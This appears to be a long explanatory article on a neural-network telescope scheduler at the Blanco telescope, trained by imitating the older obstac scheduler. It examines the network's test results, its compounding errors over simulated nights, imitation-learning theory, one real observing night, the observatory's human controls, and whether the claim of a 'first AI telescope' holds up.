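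The program can change only the weights, and each weight affects the scores of every patch in every situation. A large correction for one choice could make thousands of others worse. The program therefore averages the corrections over batches of 1,024 recorded choices and changes the weights in small steps that shrink as training proceeds. One pass through the training data takes 63 batches. Training ends when the loss on a separate set of nights stops falling, which takes about half an hour on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-center chips. The team has published the code, called skyway, and has deposited the trained model and the data from its tests in the Zenodo archive.

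The loss doesn't account for how far the network's preferred patch is from the one obstac observed. Favoring a neighboring patch incurs the same penalty as favoring one on the far side of the sky, if the probabilities are the same. The loss also can't reach zero where obstac's choices followed no pattern. If obstac took g half the time and r the other half when the network's inputs were identical, the lowest possible loss is 0.69, which the network reaches by giving each 50 percent. Its probabilities then reflect how varied obstac's behavior was, so a low probability for the top action doesn't necessarily mean that the action is a poor one.

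Huang and Ontañón show that masking sets the correction for an invalid action to zero, so the network never learns to give finished fields a low score. They also used reinforcement learning with a mask to train agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, then tested them without it. The agents' average score fell from 40 points to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest. The telescope's record of finished fields therefore has to be right, because the network's scores don't protect against repeating them.

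### Why the team kept whole nights apart

Researchers test a network on data it didn't train on to find out whether it has learned a general pattern or memorized its examples. Hur and colleagues divided their 689 nights at random, with 553 for training, 68 (8,417 choices) for deciding when to stop training and which version to keep, and 68 (7,978 choices) for the final test.

The team kept each night's exposures together when dividing the data because choices within a night are strongly correlated. Two minutes after one exposure, the Moon has hardly moved, the seeing is usually similar, and the telescope is often pointing at a nearby field. If the team had instead picked 80 percent of exposures at random for training, then for about 96 percent of the rest, the training data would have included the exposure taken just before or just after. The network could have done well by recalling that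 exposure, and the test would have been a poor measure of its performance on a new night.

The correlation also means that the network can learn less from 63,824 choices than from that many independent examples. Foster and colleagues point out that, in general, a longer recording doesn't necessarily make the copy more accurate, because the decisions in a recording depend on one another. The number of nights is a more cautious measure of how much the network had to learn from.

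Even whole nights held out for testing aren't fully independent of the training nights. The team drew them at random from all six seasons, so a test night can fall between two training nights with nearly the same Moon and a nearly identical map of unfinished fields. The test therefore measures how the network handles an unfamiliar night of a survey it was trained on. Holding out an entire season would have been a harder test.

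### What the network learned and what people built in

Hur and colleagues gave the network no reward and no scheduling rules, such as keeping below airmass 1.4, using g and r when the Moon is down, or avoiding long slews. The loss doesn't include t_eff, the measure of an exposure's quality, either. If the network chooses good targets, it does so because it learned to imitate obstac, which chose good targets.

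The mask could have contained some of these rules. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, distinguish masks that exclude only impossible actions from masks that also exclude actions a human expert would consider unwise. They tried the second kind on three industrial problems. It considerably improved the schedules for a car factory's paint shop, and in the problem of limiting peak electricity use, the program never learned to manage the load without it. But they also found that an overly strict mask can rule out the best solutions. Hur and colleagues describe a mask of the first kind, which allows an unfinished field even if it is just above the horizon or close to the Moon.

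So the network had to learn obstac's airmass limit from examples. It could, because each time obstac chose a high field, training lowered the scores of all the other valid patches, including the low ones. But the archive gave the network no direct way to rank two fields that were both too low in the sky, since obstac ruled out all such fields.

People still made many of the decisions that a scheduler depends on, including which inputs to give the network. Those inputs include airmass, seeing, sky brightness, setting time and slew distance, which are nearly all of the quantities in obstac's rules for the wide survey. The network had to learn how to weigh them. If its only inputs had been the date, the time and a list of coordinates, it would also have had to learn that these quantities matter.

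In the University of Chicago release, Drlica-Wagner says that the model learned to schedule "without being explicitly taught how the brightness of the moon" and other factors affect the data. Nobody gave the network a rule about moonlight, but it receives sky-brightness values from skybright, which already models how moonlight scatters in each filter. The network only had to learn what obstac did when the sky was bright in the g filter.

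The list of fields involves even more human judgment. Neilsen and colleagues write that the survey's scientists chose a region away from the dust and crowded stars of the Milky Way, and as far from the Moon's path as their other needs allowed. They also wanted it to overlap the area mapped by the South Pole Telescope, which detects galaxy clusters in microwaves, so that the two projects could compare measurements. The scientists set the number of visits to each field and the exposure times, which in Y were usually half the standard 90 seconds. The network can't add fields or visits, or lengthen exposures.

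## How well did it schedule past nights, and why did it fall behind?

The network closely matched obstac when it made single decisions, but it fell behind when it scheduled whole nights. Hur and colleagues ran both tests on the 68 nights they had kept out of training. Over a simulated night, the network's exposures started out about as good as obstac's and ended about 13 percent worse.

### Single decisions

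In the single-decision test, the network chose a target in each of the 7,978 situations that obstac had faced on those nights. The test then moved to the next situation in the archive whatever the network had chosen, so a mistake couldn't affect later decisions.

The network picked the same filter as obstac 61.4 percent of the time, about three times as often as a random pick from five filters would. It picked the same patch of sky 24.3 percent of the time, while a random pick from the 6,080 patches above the horizon would almost never match. Its patch was within 5 degrees of obstac's 81.3 percent of the time, and the median distance between them was 2.08 degrees, a little more than the width of one patch.

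These match rates look low partly because obstac often had several equally good options. Suppose it had used all five filters equally often, and had chosen between g and r, and between z and Y, by tossing a coin. A perfect copy of its rules would then match every i exposure but half of the others, or 60 percent in total. The real archive doesn't follow these exact proportions, but most of the network's filter disagreements are between g and r or between z and Y. Similarly, if four neighboring patches are equally good, a scheduler that always picks one of the four will match obstac's patch a quarter of the time.

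It is more useful to check whether the network's choices were as good as obstac's. On average, they were:

| Average over the test decisions | Network | obstac |
|---|---|---|
| Airmass | 1.189 | 1.190 |
| Distance from the Moon | 92.7° | 92.8° |
| Estimated t_eff | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Slew | 1.65° | 4.72° |

The full distributions of airmass, Moon distance and t_eff also agree closely, so the averages aren't hiding large errors that cancel out.

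The slews are the exception. Most slews by both obstac and the network were shorter than about 2 degrees, but obstac occasionally made a long one and the network rarely did. A few long slews are enough to produce the difference in the averages. If every short slew were 1.65 degrees and every long one 60 degrees, one long slew in 19 would raise the average to 4.72 degrees. That is about six long slews on a night of 116 exposures.

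In this test, the shorter slews look like an improvement. They save time, and the chosen fields are just as good.

### Whole nights

For the second test, the team started a simulator at obstac's first exposure of each night and let the network make every choice after that. After each choice, the simulator moved the telescope to the chosen field, advanced the clock, updated the list of unfinished fields and gave the network the updated conditions. This is called a closed-loop rollout because each decision affects the conditions for the next one.

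The simulator doesn't model interruptions for bad weather or other observing programs. The team treated gaps of more than five minutes between obstac's exposures as interruptions, and removed the network's simulated exposures from those periods. Otherwise the comparison could have counted exposures that the network made during a simulated night when a storm had stopped the real observing. The team also excluded one night because obstac had taken too few exposures.

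On every test night, the two schedules diverged early and stayed different, so the team compared nightly averages instead of individual exposures. The network's t_eff per exposure was 6.9 ± 3.4 percent below obstac's, which is equivalent to losing about 40 minutes of observing in a ten-hour night.

Hur and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a jackknife, which repeats the calculation with one night left out each time and measures how much the result changes. They don't say whether 3.4 is one standard error or a 95 percent interval. If it is a standard error, the 95 percent interval for the average loss runs from just above zero to almost 14 percent.

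The difference in t_eff grew over the night, from consistent with zero at the start to about 13 percent toward the end, while the network's airmass rose to about 9 percent above obstac's. Airmass is geometric, so the airmass result doesn't depend on any estimate of the sky conditions. The whole distribution of t_eff also shifted, so the loss came from many slightly worse exposures rather than a few very bad ones.

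The higher airmass is enough to explain the loss. According to the formulas in Neilsen and colleagues, going from an airmass of 1.19 to 1.30 cuts t_eff by about 16 percent on a clear, dark night when the blur straight overhead is 0.9 arcseconds.

### Estimating the quality of images nobody took

The network's exposures were simulated, so the team estimated their t_eff. For each one, they took what the camera had measured at about the same time that night and adjusted it for the field and filter the network chose.

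Suppose the network picks a field at airmass 1.3 in the i filter, when the archive shows 1.0 arcsecond of blur in i at airmass 1.1. The estimator first removes the 0.45 arcseconds from the telescope and camera. Because the squares of the two blurs add, the atmosphere's part is √(1.0² − 0.45²), or 0.89 arcseconds. This part grows as airmass to the power 3/5, so it would be 0.84 overhead and 0.99 at airmass 1.3. Adding back the telescope and camera blur, again as squares, gives 1.08 arcseconds, so the blur factor in t_eff is (0.9 / 1.08)², or 0.69.

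The estimator takes the sky brightness that the skybright program predicts for that field, filter and time, and corrects it by the program's error in the night's real exposures. If skybright predicts a sky 0.15 magnitudes brighter than the dark reference, and the camera has been measuring skies 0.05 magnitudes brighter than predicted, the total is 0.20 magnitudes, which gives a factor of 0.83. In clear air, the estimated t_eff is therefore 0.69 × 0.83, or 0.57.

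The estimator is least reliable when there are clouds, because the camera measured them only where obstac was pointing. The estimator assumes that they dimmed the whole sky equally, and it ignores the first 0.2 magnitudes of combined dimming from air and cloud. In the example, a cloud that dims stars by half a magnitude would lower t_eff to 0.31, even if the network's field was in a clear part of the sky.

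To test the method, the team estimated the t_eff of each real exposure on the test nights from the other exposures that night, and compared the result with the measured value. The estimates were too low by 0.003 on average, with a scatter of 0.064, about a tenth of a typical t_eff. A 6.9 percent loss from an average of 0.67 is about 0.046, roughly 15 times the bias. The bias also didn't change with airmass, which matters because the network's fields were lower in the sky than obstac's. The team applied the estimator to both schedules, so errors common to the two should largely cancel.

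This check was easier than the task itself, though, because obstac usually moved only a short distance between exposures. The neighboring measurements therefore came from almost the same part of the sky, often through the same cloud. In a simulated night, the network might point the telescope at a different part of the sky. Obstac also kept to an airmass of 1.4 or less, so the check provides little evidence about fields lower in the sky.

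The assumption about clouds probably adds more noise than bias. Like the network, Obstac had no live information about clouds, so there is little reason to think it was better at avoiding them. But light from a field low in the sky crosses a layer of cloud at a slant, so more of it is lost. The estimator doesn't account for this, so the network's real loss on cloudy nights could be a little larger than the estimate.

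### Depth and evenness

A survey also needs even coverage, so for each scheduler the team added up the t_eff of each field's exposures over the test nights. The mean of these totals over all fields, counting unvisited fields as zero, measures depth. The standard deviation divided by the mean measures unevenness.

For example, if a scheduler gives each of four fields a total of 1, the mean is 1 and the unevenness is 0. If it gives one field a total of 4 and the other three 0, the mean is still 1, but the unevenness is 1.7.

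The team compared the network with obstac and with two simple programs. Both programs pick a filter at random and consider the fields below airmass 1.8 that still need that filter. One then chooses a field at random, which spreads exposures evenly but wastes time on long slews. The other chooses the closest field, which saves time but leaves much of the map untouched.

The network accumulated about 50 percent more depth than random choice and covered the map much more evenly than the shortest-slew program. Both are easy to beat because neither accounts for the Moon or prioritizes fields high in the sky. The network reached a similar depth to obstac but covered the map less evenly.

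Hur and colleagues don't explain why the depth was similar when each exposure was worth about 7 percent less, but shorter slews probably left time for more exposures. A 60-degree slew takes about two minutes longer than a short one, roughly the time of one exposure. Replacing six of these long slews with short ones on a night of 116 exposures would leave time for about 5 percent more.

The network's uneven coverage might have been a bigger problem in a real survey. In the test, each night began with obstac's record of which fields were finished, so gaps the network left on one night did not carry over to the next. A scheduler running for a whole season would have to return to the fields it had missed, and some of them might have set by then.

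### Following fields down

The short slews probably caused the rise in airmass. In the single-decision test, the network made every choice from obstac's archived telescope position. If obstac had made a long slew to a higher part of the sky, the network's next decision started there, even if the network would not have made that slew. In a rollout, each decision starts from where the network's previous choice left the telescope.

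The network's slews were almost the same length in both tests, so it didn't start behaving differently when it was on its own. But a preference that was harmless for one decision had consequences over a whole night, because the sky kept turning. The table follows a field that starts overhead at Cerro Tololo, using the formulas in Neilsen and colleagues for a clear, dark night with 0.9 arcseconds of blur:

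| Hours after the field was overhead | Airmass | t_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.38 |

A scheduler that stayed on one field would lose about as much in the third hour as in the first two combined. The network moved between fields, so it wouldn't have fallen behind this fast, but a scheduler that stays in one region too long loses more each hour than the hour before.

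Obstac's way of scheduling left little room for error. Neilsen and colleagues report that it took most of its wide-survey exposures within three hours after a field had passed its highest point. Small moves to the east and occasional long slews kept it from following those fields toward the western horizon. The network copied the preference for western fields much better than the long slews.

Hur and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. They measured the short slews, higher airmass and lower t_eff, and found that the telescope drifted toward setting fields only in the rollouts. They call this pattern "suggestive of compounding error" and write that the preference for short slews may keep the telescope pointed at a region of sky while that region sets.

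The errors could have compounded in two ways. A constant preference for nearby fields could have added up over the night. The network could also have made more mistakes as it reached situations that were rare in its training data, such as fields close to the airmass limit with no better ones nearby. The steady length of the slews suggests the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. To find out, the team would need to know what obstac would have done in the situations the network reached, and the archive doesn't contain that.

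### Why the most probable field is nearly always close

The network assigns probability to long slews. When the team added up its probabilities by slew distance, the totals closely matched the slews that obstac had made. The long slews disappear when the scheduler takes the single most probable action.

Suppose the network assigns a total probability of 60 percent to 20 nearby patches and 40 percent to 400 distant ones, spread evenly within each group. Each nearby patch then has a probability of 3 percent, and each distant one has 0.1 percent. The scheduler picks the most probable patch, so it stays nearby even though the total probability of a long slew is 40 percent. Given the same probabilities 100 times, it would stay nearby every time, while a scheduler that drew its actions at random according to those probabilities would make about 40 long slews.

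Even if the network gave a 90 percent probability that a long slew was right, each distant patch would have a probability of only 0.225 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for each nearby one. A distant patch would have the highest probability only if the chance of a long slew were above 20/21, or about 95 percent.

This happens because obstac's nearby choices were concentrated in a few patches, while its long slews could end almost anywhere. Taking the most probable action is sensible when one option is clearly best, but here the probability of a long slew is split among hundreds of candidates. A nearby patch can therefore rank first even when the network assigns a fairly high total probability to moving away.

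Hur and colleagues base this part of the explanation on what they call "preliminary checks," which used only situations from the archive. A direct test would be a rollout in which the scheduler draws its actions at random according to the network's probabilities, but they don't report one. If airmass stayed close to obstac's in that rollout, the main problem would be how the scheduler chooses from the probabilities, and if airmass still rose, the probabilities would be at fault too. Random draws would have a drawback, however, because the scheduler would sometimes pick a target to which the network gives a low probability.

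### How small errors can add up

Researchers knew about this weakness of imitation long before anyone tried it on a telescope. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in this form:

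cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

Here T is the number of consecutive decisions (the horizon), and ε is the probability that the copy makes a mistake in a situation the expert would encounter. The penalty for each decision is at most 1.

The bound contains a square because one mistake can lead to many more. At any step, the copy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to follow, and in the worst case it gets every remaining decision wrong. A first mistake at step 1 can therefore mean T wrong decisions, one at step 2 can mean T − 1, and so on. Adding these up and multiplying by ε gives about half of T²ε, which is within the bound.

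On a night of 116 decisions with an error rate of one in a thousand, independent mistakes would add up to a loss of about 0.1, while the bound allows a loss of up to 13.5. If the night were twice as long, the loss from independent mistakes would double and the bound would quadruple. Ross and colleagues point out that for some problems the loss does grow as fast as the bound.

The bound can't predict the network's loss at the Blanco. With 116 decisions, it allows for every one to be wrong once the error rate exceeds 1/116, or 0.9 percent. It counts every difference from obstac's choice as a mistake, and the network picked a different patch three-quarters of the time, although most of those differences did no harm.

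The bound still describes how the loss grows. If the deficit rose in a straight line from zero to 13 percent, the average would be 6.5 percent, close to the measured 6.9. When the deficit rises steadily, the total loss is proportional to the square of the night's length, so half a night would lose about a quarter as much as a full one.

Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound, uTε, for tasks in which the expert could recover from a mistake. The term u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right afterwards, and ε is the copy's error rate in the situations it gets into. At the Blanco, u should be small on any one night, because if obstac took over a telescope that was pointing too low, it could slew to a better field in about four minutes at most. The network has trouble recovering because it rarely makes the move that would correct the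 mistake.

### When the bound is too pessimistic

Later work showed that behavior cloning can do much better than the T² bound suggests. Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which the Blanco team also used. They proved that the limit on how far the copy falls short of the expert grows only in proportion to the horizon, provided that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and some setting of the network's weights can reproduce its choices exactly. The copy may still lose more over a long night than a short one, but the limit on the fraction it loses stays the same. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, this fraction didn't grow with the length of the run.

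The Blanco network meets some of the result's conditions, since it uses the required loss and the same weights for every decision of the night. But it can't reproduce obstac exactly, because it doesn't receive the tiling numbers or obstac's settings. Obstac's choices therefore look partly random from the network's inputs alone. Foster and colleagues show that when an expert really is random, the number of recorded nights needed can still grow with the square of the horizon.

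The guarantee for random experts also applies to a copy that draws its actions from the learned probabilities. A scheduler that always takes the most probable action follows a different policy, with far fewer long slews, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that when no setting of the weights can reproduce the expert exactly, errors can again grow with the horizon. This can happen even if some setting gives a good copy, because training may not find it. One of their examples is an expert that uses the whole history and a copy that uses only the present situation. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested a related case with simulated walking robots, in which the expert had full information and the copy had only images. Imitation became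 less competitive with reinforcement learning as the team added random noise to the robots' movements. The Blanco network also has less information than its expert and has to deal with unpredictable weather.

The network has one advantage over many robots because it chooses from a fixed list of actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions can vary smoothly, like the angle of a steering wheel, an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system it controls is stable on its own. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem appears milder when situations and actions come from a fixed set. That fits the Blanco result, where the network lost about an eighth of its image quality by the end of a night but didn't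 fail completely.

### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which adds the missing situations to the training data:

1. Train the copy on the expert's recorded decisions.
2. Let the copy run by itself, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again on everything, and repeat.

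DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a car-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.* In theory, DAgger can achieve the milder bound because the copy now trains on the situations its own actions create.

DAgger would be well suited to correcting the drift at the Blanco. If the network had followed its fields down to airmass 1.5, Obstac would reject all of them and slew to a higher part of the sky. With enough such examples, the network would learn to give low fields almost no probability. A distant patch could then have the highest probability, even though the long slews are spread over hundreds of patches.

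Because obstac is a program, running it thousands of times would be more practical than asking a human expert thousands of questions. Neilsen and colleagues describe how the survey team ran it in large batches of simulations and recorded the version and settings used for each. The hard part would be rebuilding the right setup, because obstac needs a database of the survey's progress, and its output for a night in 2014 should be based on that season's rules.

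More recent work suggests that this kind of training helps with planning problems. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower costs in an assignment problem when the learner could keep querying the expert than when it had only fixed examples. Querying helped most when the expert had full information, but it made training take more than twice as long, even with a simpler expert.

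*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that DAgger's guarantees assume the copy can learn to do well in the situations it visits, and don't promise good results from limited data. Even with DAgger, the network would have to guess at some of the answers if it still lacked the tiling numbers and obstac's settings. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the copy can't represent the expert, errors can grow with the horizon even for methods that query the expert.

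Another approach is to stop copying choices that make no difference. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, point out that cloning tries to reproduce everything the expert does, including arbitrary choices between equally good options, such as obstac's choices between g and r. Their method instead learns how valuable each action is, while querying the expert about situations the copy gets into. On standard control tasks it outperformed both cloning and DAgger, especially when the copy's network was much smaller than the expert's.

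Hur and colleagues don't report trying either method. They plan to use reinforcement learning, which would also train the network on the results of its own decisions.

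## How did it perform on the real telescope, and what was left to people?

On its one published night at the real telescope, the network did about as well as the simulator predicted. It ran from 4:48 to 10:00 UTC on 24 June 2026, which was 12:48 a.m. to 6:00 a.m. in Chile. In those 5.2 hours the camera took 149 exposures in the g, r, i and z filters, and Hur and colleagues report an average t_eff of 0.75.

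The reported standard deviation, which measures how much the exposures differed from one another, is 0.26. If the values followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fell between 0.49 and 1.01. The uncertainty of the average is much smaller, about 0.26 / √149, or 0.02. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because exposures taken a few minutes apart share the same conditions. Together, the 149 exposures were equivalent to about 112 taken in nominal conditions.

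The telescope took one exposure every 126 seconds on average. Dark Energy Survey exposures usually lasted 90 seconds, and Neilsen and colleagues put the shortest gap between two of them at about 27 seconds, so a new exposure could usually start every 117 seconds at best. Hur and colleagues don't give the exposure time for the June run. If it was also 90 seconds, delays beyond the minimum gap totaled only about 21 minutes. That is enough time for about six of the Blanco's longest slews, so most moves must have been short, as they were in the simulations.

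The scheduler was free to make long slews or point low in the sky, but Hur and colleagues write that it "consistently chose reasonable targets." They don't report the airmass of those targets, so the paper doesn't show whether the telescope drifted toward setting fields as it had in simulation. Other astronomers could check using the run's data, which the team included in its Zenodo deposit.

### The Moon set partway through

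The run began almost exactly in the middle of the night, and the last exposures came about a quarter of an hour before the first trace of dawn. In the nearby city of La Serena, the Sun set at 17:53 and rose at 7:40 around that date, according to time.tz's *Sunrise & Sunset Times in La Serena, Chile*.

*Astronomical Events, June 2026*, a calendar from the Philippine weather agency PAGASA, lists a first-quarter Moon on 21 June and a full Moon on 29 June (UTC). The Moon was therefore about 73 percent lit on the 24th. By calculation, it was about 25 degrees above the western horizon at Cerro Tololo when the run began, and it set at about 3 a.m. The network had roughly two hours of moonlight followed by three hours of dark sky.

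This would be a good test of how the network chooses filters, but Hur and colleagues report only that it used four filters, not how often or when it used each one. Obstac kept to g, r and i when the Moon was down, and g and r were rarely worth using when it was up. A network that copied Obstac faithfully should have used mostly i and z at first, then much more g and r after 3 a.m.

The published evidence about the Moon comes from the archived nights. For each filter, the distribution of the Moon's height when the network chose it closely matched the distribution when obstac did. So the network probably changed filters as the Moon set in June, but the published results don't confirm it. They also don't explain the absence of Y, which obstac often used interchangeably with z. The list of fields may not have required any Y exposures.

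### Running the same night again

After the run, the team had the same network schedule the half-night again in the simulator, using the same candidate fields and the seeing the camera had measured. The simulated telescope observed the same number of fields as the real one and covered 92 percent of the field and filter pairs the real one had observed. The average t_eff was again 0.75, and the running total stayed close to the real one throughout.

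The replay tests whether the simulator is reliable. Errors in its slew times, field positions or sky brightness would change the network's inputs and eventually its choices. For example, if the simulator had underestimated the time for each exposure by ten seconds, it would have fitted about 13 extra exposures into the half-night.

The simulator's agreement with a real night also makes the network's 6.9 percent deficit on past nights more believable, since a faulty simulator could have produced that deficit. Hur and colleagues write that the agreement fits the other explanation, that the network copies obstac less closely as a night goes on.

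The matching averages are less impressive than they look, though. The team gave the simulator the measured seeing, so it didn't have to predict it. Most of the simulated exposures were also of fields that the camera had observed through the same filter, so the quality estimates could draw on measurements of nearly the same images. And because the weather was good, the replay barely tested the estimator's weakest assumption, that clouds dim the whole sky equally.

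The replay can't show whether another scheduler would have done better. The same network produced both the real and the simulated schedule, so any flaw in its choices would have lowered both averages. No other scheduler ran during the half-night, and Hur and colleagues don't report a simulation of obstac for those hours. If the network had again scored 6.9 percent below obstac, obstac would have averaged about 0.81, and the replay would still have matched the real run.

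The 0.75 is not directly comparable with obstac's average of 0.67 in the single-decision test on archived nights. The June figure comes from a few good hours, while obstac's average covers 68 nights with all kinds of weather.

### One good half-night in winter

Even a direct comparison on 24 June would probably not have shown which scheduler was better. If two schedulers had each taken 149 exposures with the same spread of 0.26, the difference between their averages would have had a standard error of about 0.03, or 4 percent of 0.75. A real deficit of 6.9 percent would have been less than two standard errors, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The team would need several nights, preferably alternating the schedulers so that both had similar conditions.

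Hur and colleagues describe the weather as particularly good for the season. June is winter in Chile. The week before the Blanco run, clouds and snow kept the main telescope at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, on neighboring Cerro Pachón, closed for four nights and cut short two others, according to Rubin Observatory's *2026-06-19 Early Operations Update* (2026). Most of the images it did take were through cloud. During the week of the run, clouds closed Rubin's dome for one more night, according to Rubin Observatory's *2026-06-26 Early Operations Update* (2026).

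The network had never trained on a June night, because the Dark Energy Survey observed from August to February. But its training data included the same sky, because the stars above Cerro Tololo at 1 a.m. in late June are in the same places at about 8:30 p.m. at the end of August, when the survey's first season began. That overlap does not extend to winter storms, and Hur and colleagues say the system needs more runs in other seasons and weather.

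The universities reported another run, but neither the University of Chicago release nor Thompson gives its date, number of exposures or image quality. Hur and colleagues describe the autonomous deployment as "only a single night."

This is weak evidence for Drlica-Wagner's judgment that the system's performance is "comparable to a human's ability." The June run supports only the narrower claim that the network can schedule five hours of observations in good weather without obvious blunders. To compare it with a person, the team would have to give an experienced observer the same fields under similar conditions. The result might also depend on the weather, because an observer can look at the clouds.

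In the release, Drlica-Wagner also cited a more practical achievement, which was building the infrastructure needed to put the system on a national telescope. The team's software passes live measurements to a scheduler and sends the scheduler's choices to the Blanco's control system. The software doesn't depend on a particular network, so the team can later connect a better one without rebuilding the rest.

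### What people and older software did

The camera could already carry out an observation by itself. *Preparing Observing Scripts*, a guide from the Cerro Tololo observatory (CTIO), explains how astronomers write a request as a few lines of text giving a position, a filter, an exposure time in seconds and a number of repeats. The control system then moves the telescope and dome, sets the filter, focuses, finds stars to guide on, takes the image and stores it.

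The network outputs only the position and the filter, so the exposure time must have come from the list of fields or from settings in the surrounding software. People had also decided which fields were on the list and which exposures each one still needed. Hur and colleagues don't name the survey or project the fields belonged to.

People normally stay involved throughout the night, too. According to NOIRLab's *Dark Energy Camera (DECam)*, astronomers observe "classically," meaning at the telescope, although they can arrange to work remotely. The observatory doesn't offer a queue service that would carry out their observations for them.

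CTIO's *Remote Observing at Blanco* describes how the mountain staff keep control when the astronomers are elsewhere. An astronomer can't start observing until the telescope operator approves a request for "observer" status. The operator takes the first images and corrects the telescope's pointing. Only people on the mountain can switch Vsub, a voltage the camera's detectors need in order to work. The astronomer has to keep a line open to the mountain all night.

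These are the observatory's standing procedures, not a record of what happened on 24 June. Hur and colleagues don't say whether their team was in the control room, who was on duty, or whether anyone had to step in. But under those procedures, the mountain staff could have stopped the run at any time by closing the dome.

The camera also has protections that work no matter who or what picks the target. CTIO's *DECam Safety Precautions* (2012) explains that the shutter won't open within 10 degrees of the Moon or when the surroundings are too bright. Light sensors next to the detectors cut power to them if too much light gets in. Observers may use the camera only while the Sun is at least 10 degrees below the horizon. These protections prevent damage but don't ensure good images. For example, the camera would still take an image 15 degrees from the Moon, which the Dark Energy Survey would have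 ruled out because it kept 30 degrees away.

The network took over the job that obstac had done for the Dark Energy Survey, and the observers and operators still had theirs.

### Wind, humidity and the dome

The mountain staff decide when to open and close the dome. NOIRLab's *Bad weather protocol at CTIO* requires them to close it in any of these conditions:

- The wind has averaged more than 45 miles per hour over the last 30 minutes.
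- Humidity has reached 85 percent.
- The main mirror is less than 2°C above the temperature at which dew would form on it.
- There is snow in the dome.

Staff may also close earlier if they see a risk. As humidity rises, the night assistant goes outside every 15 to 30 minutes to look for low clouds or moisture near the dome. An observer who disagrees with a closure can contact a support scientist and, as a last resort, the observatory's director. Under *Thermal Control Procedures* (Walker and Boccas 1999, revised by Walker in 2020), night assistants must not permit observing beyond the limits and must report any astronomer who won't listen.

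The network doesn't have to do anything when the dome closes, but strong wind can affect which fields it should choose while the dome is open. When the wind is above 25 miles per hour, observers must not point the telescope into it, because it can shake the telescope and blow dust onto the mirror. The dome can stay open until the wind reaches 45 miles per hour, so on some nights only part of the sky is off limits. The network's inputs don't include wind speed or direction, so it could choose a field directly upwind, and someone would have to take such fields off the list or stop the run.

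Reopening after bad weather could cause another problem. The network's seeing forecast relies on exposures from the last 15 minutes, but staff usually wait for 30 minutes of stable conditions before reopening, so there would be no recent exposures. Hur and colleagues don't explain how the system handles this gap.

### Could it respond to clouds?

Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in *ИИ впервые самостоятельно спланировал работу телескопа*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, that the network corrected the observing plan in real time as cloud cover changed. According to a vaguer caption in the University of Chicago release, the system revised its schedule as "weather and other conditions changed."

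Hur and colleagues list no measurement of cloud among the network's inputs. The inputs include sky brightness, but that value comes from the skybright model rather than the camera, so moonlight reflecting off a cloud wouldn't change it.

If a bank of cloud covers the western sky and blocks half the starlight there, the t_eff of a western field falls to a quarter of its clear-sky value. But the cloud doesn't change the field's airmass, setting time, distance from the Moon or predicted sky brightness, so the network gives the field the same score as on a clear night. If that score is the highest, the telescope observes the field through the cloud, even if the eastern sky is clear.

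Cloud could still influence the network indirectly. If the images became blurrier as the weather worsened, the seeing forecast would change within a few exposures. The forecast draws on 15 minutes of data, which is about seven exposures at the pace of the June run. But thin cloud can dim stars without blurring them much, and the forecast is a single value for the whole sky, so it can't show which part is clear.

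The observatory's information about clouds goes to people. Under CTIO's remote-observing instructions, astronomers should keep several weather displays open, including webcams and pictures from RASICAM, an infrared camera that photographs clouds across the whole sky. Astronomers also need to be able to change their list of exposures during the night. If the sky is completely overcast, NOIRLab has the night assistant or another staff member decide with the observer whether to close the dome. The dome must close if the clouds are thick and dark.

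The claim of real-time adjustment is accurate for conditions other than clouds. The network makes each choice using current values for the seeing, the Moon and the unfinished fields, rather than following a fixed plan. The weather was good on 24 June, so the run couldn't show how much the missing cloud data would matter.

### How autonomous was the telescope?

Hur and colleagues call the deployment autonomous, which fairly describes how the telescope got its targets during those five hours. But *Astra* (2026), a paper about open-source software for running observatories, reserves "fully autonomous" for observatories that schedule many nights, continuously check their own safety and recover from errors without people. It uses "robotic" for telescopes that use live data to change how they observe.

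By those definitions, the Blanco was closer to robotic on 24 June. The network used fresh seeing measurements to choose targets, but the observatory's procedures left people in charge of the dome and decisions about the weather, and the run lasted only half a night. The robotic telescopes on Cerro Tololo need less supervision. NOIRLab describes them as "completely autonomous," and its rules for opening and closing domes don't apply to them.

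## Was this the first telescope to schedule itself?

No, programs had been choosing targets for telescopes for decades, including obstac on the Blanco itself. The team's claim to a first is narrower and comes in three versions.

Northwestern and the University of Chicago made the broadest claim in the headline they both put on their releases, "First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing." In the text, they claim only that this was the first time an AI system had planned and adapted observations on a national facility. Hur and colleagues are more careful, claiming only the first "real-world, real-time deployment" of a "learned" scheduler for a "leadership-class national observatory." They don't define "leadership-class," a term more common for supercomputers, but it presumably means a large telescope that many astronomers share.

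The headline is wrong under any common meaning of "AI." In the broad sense, a program that does planning a skilled person would otherwise do, the Hubble Space Telescope had AI in 1990. In the narrower sense of a trained neural network, AI was sending targets to a telescope in California in 2023. Judging the other two versions of the claim requires a closer look at what the earlier systems did.

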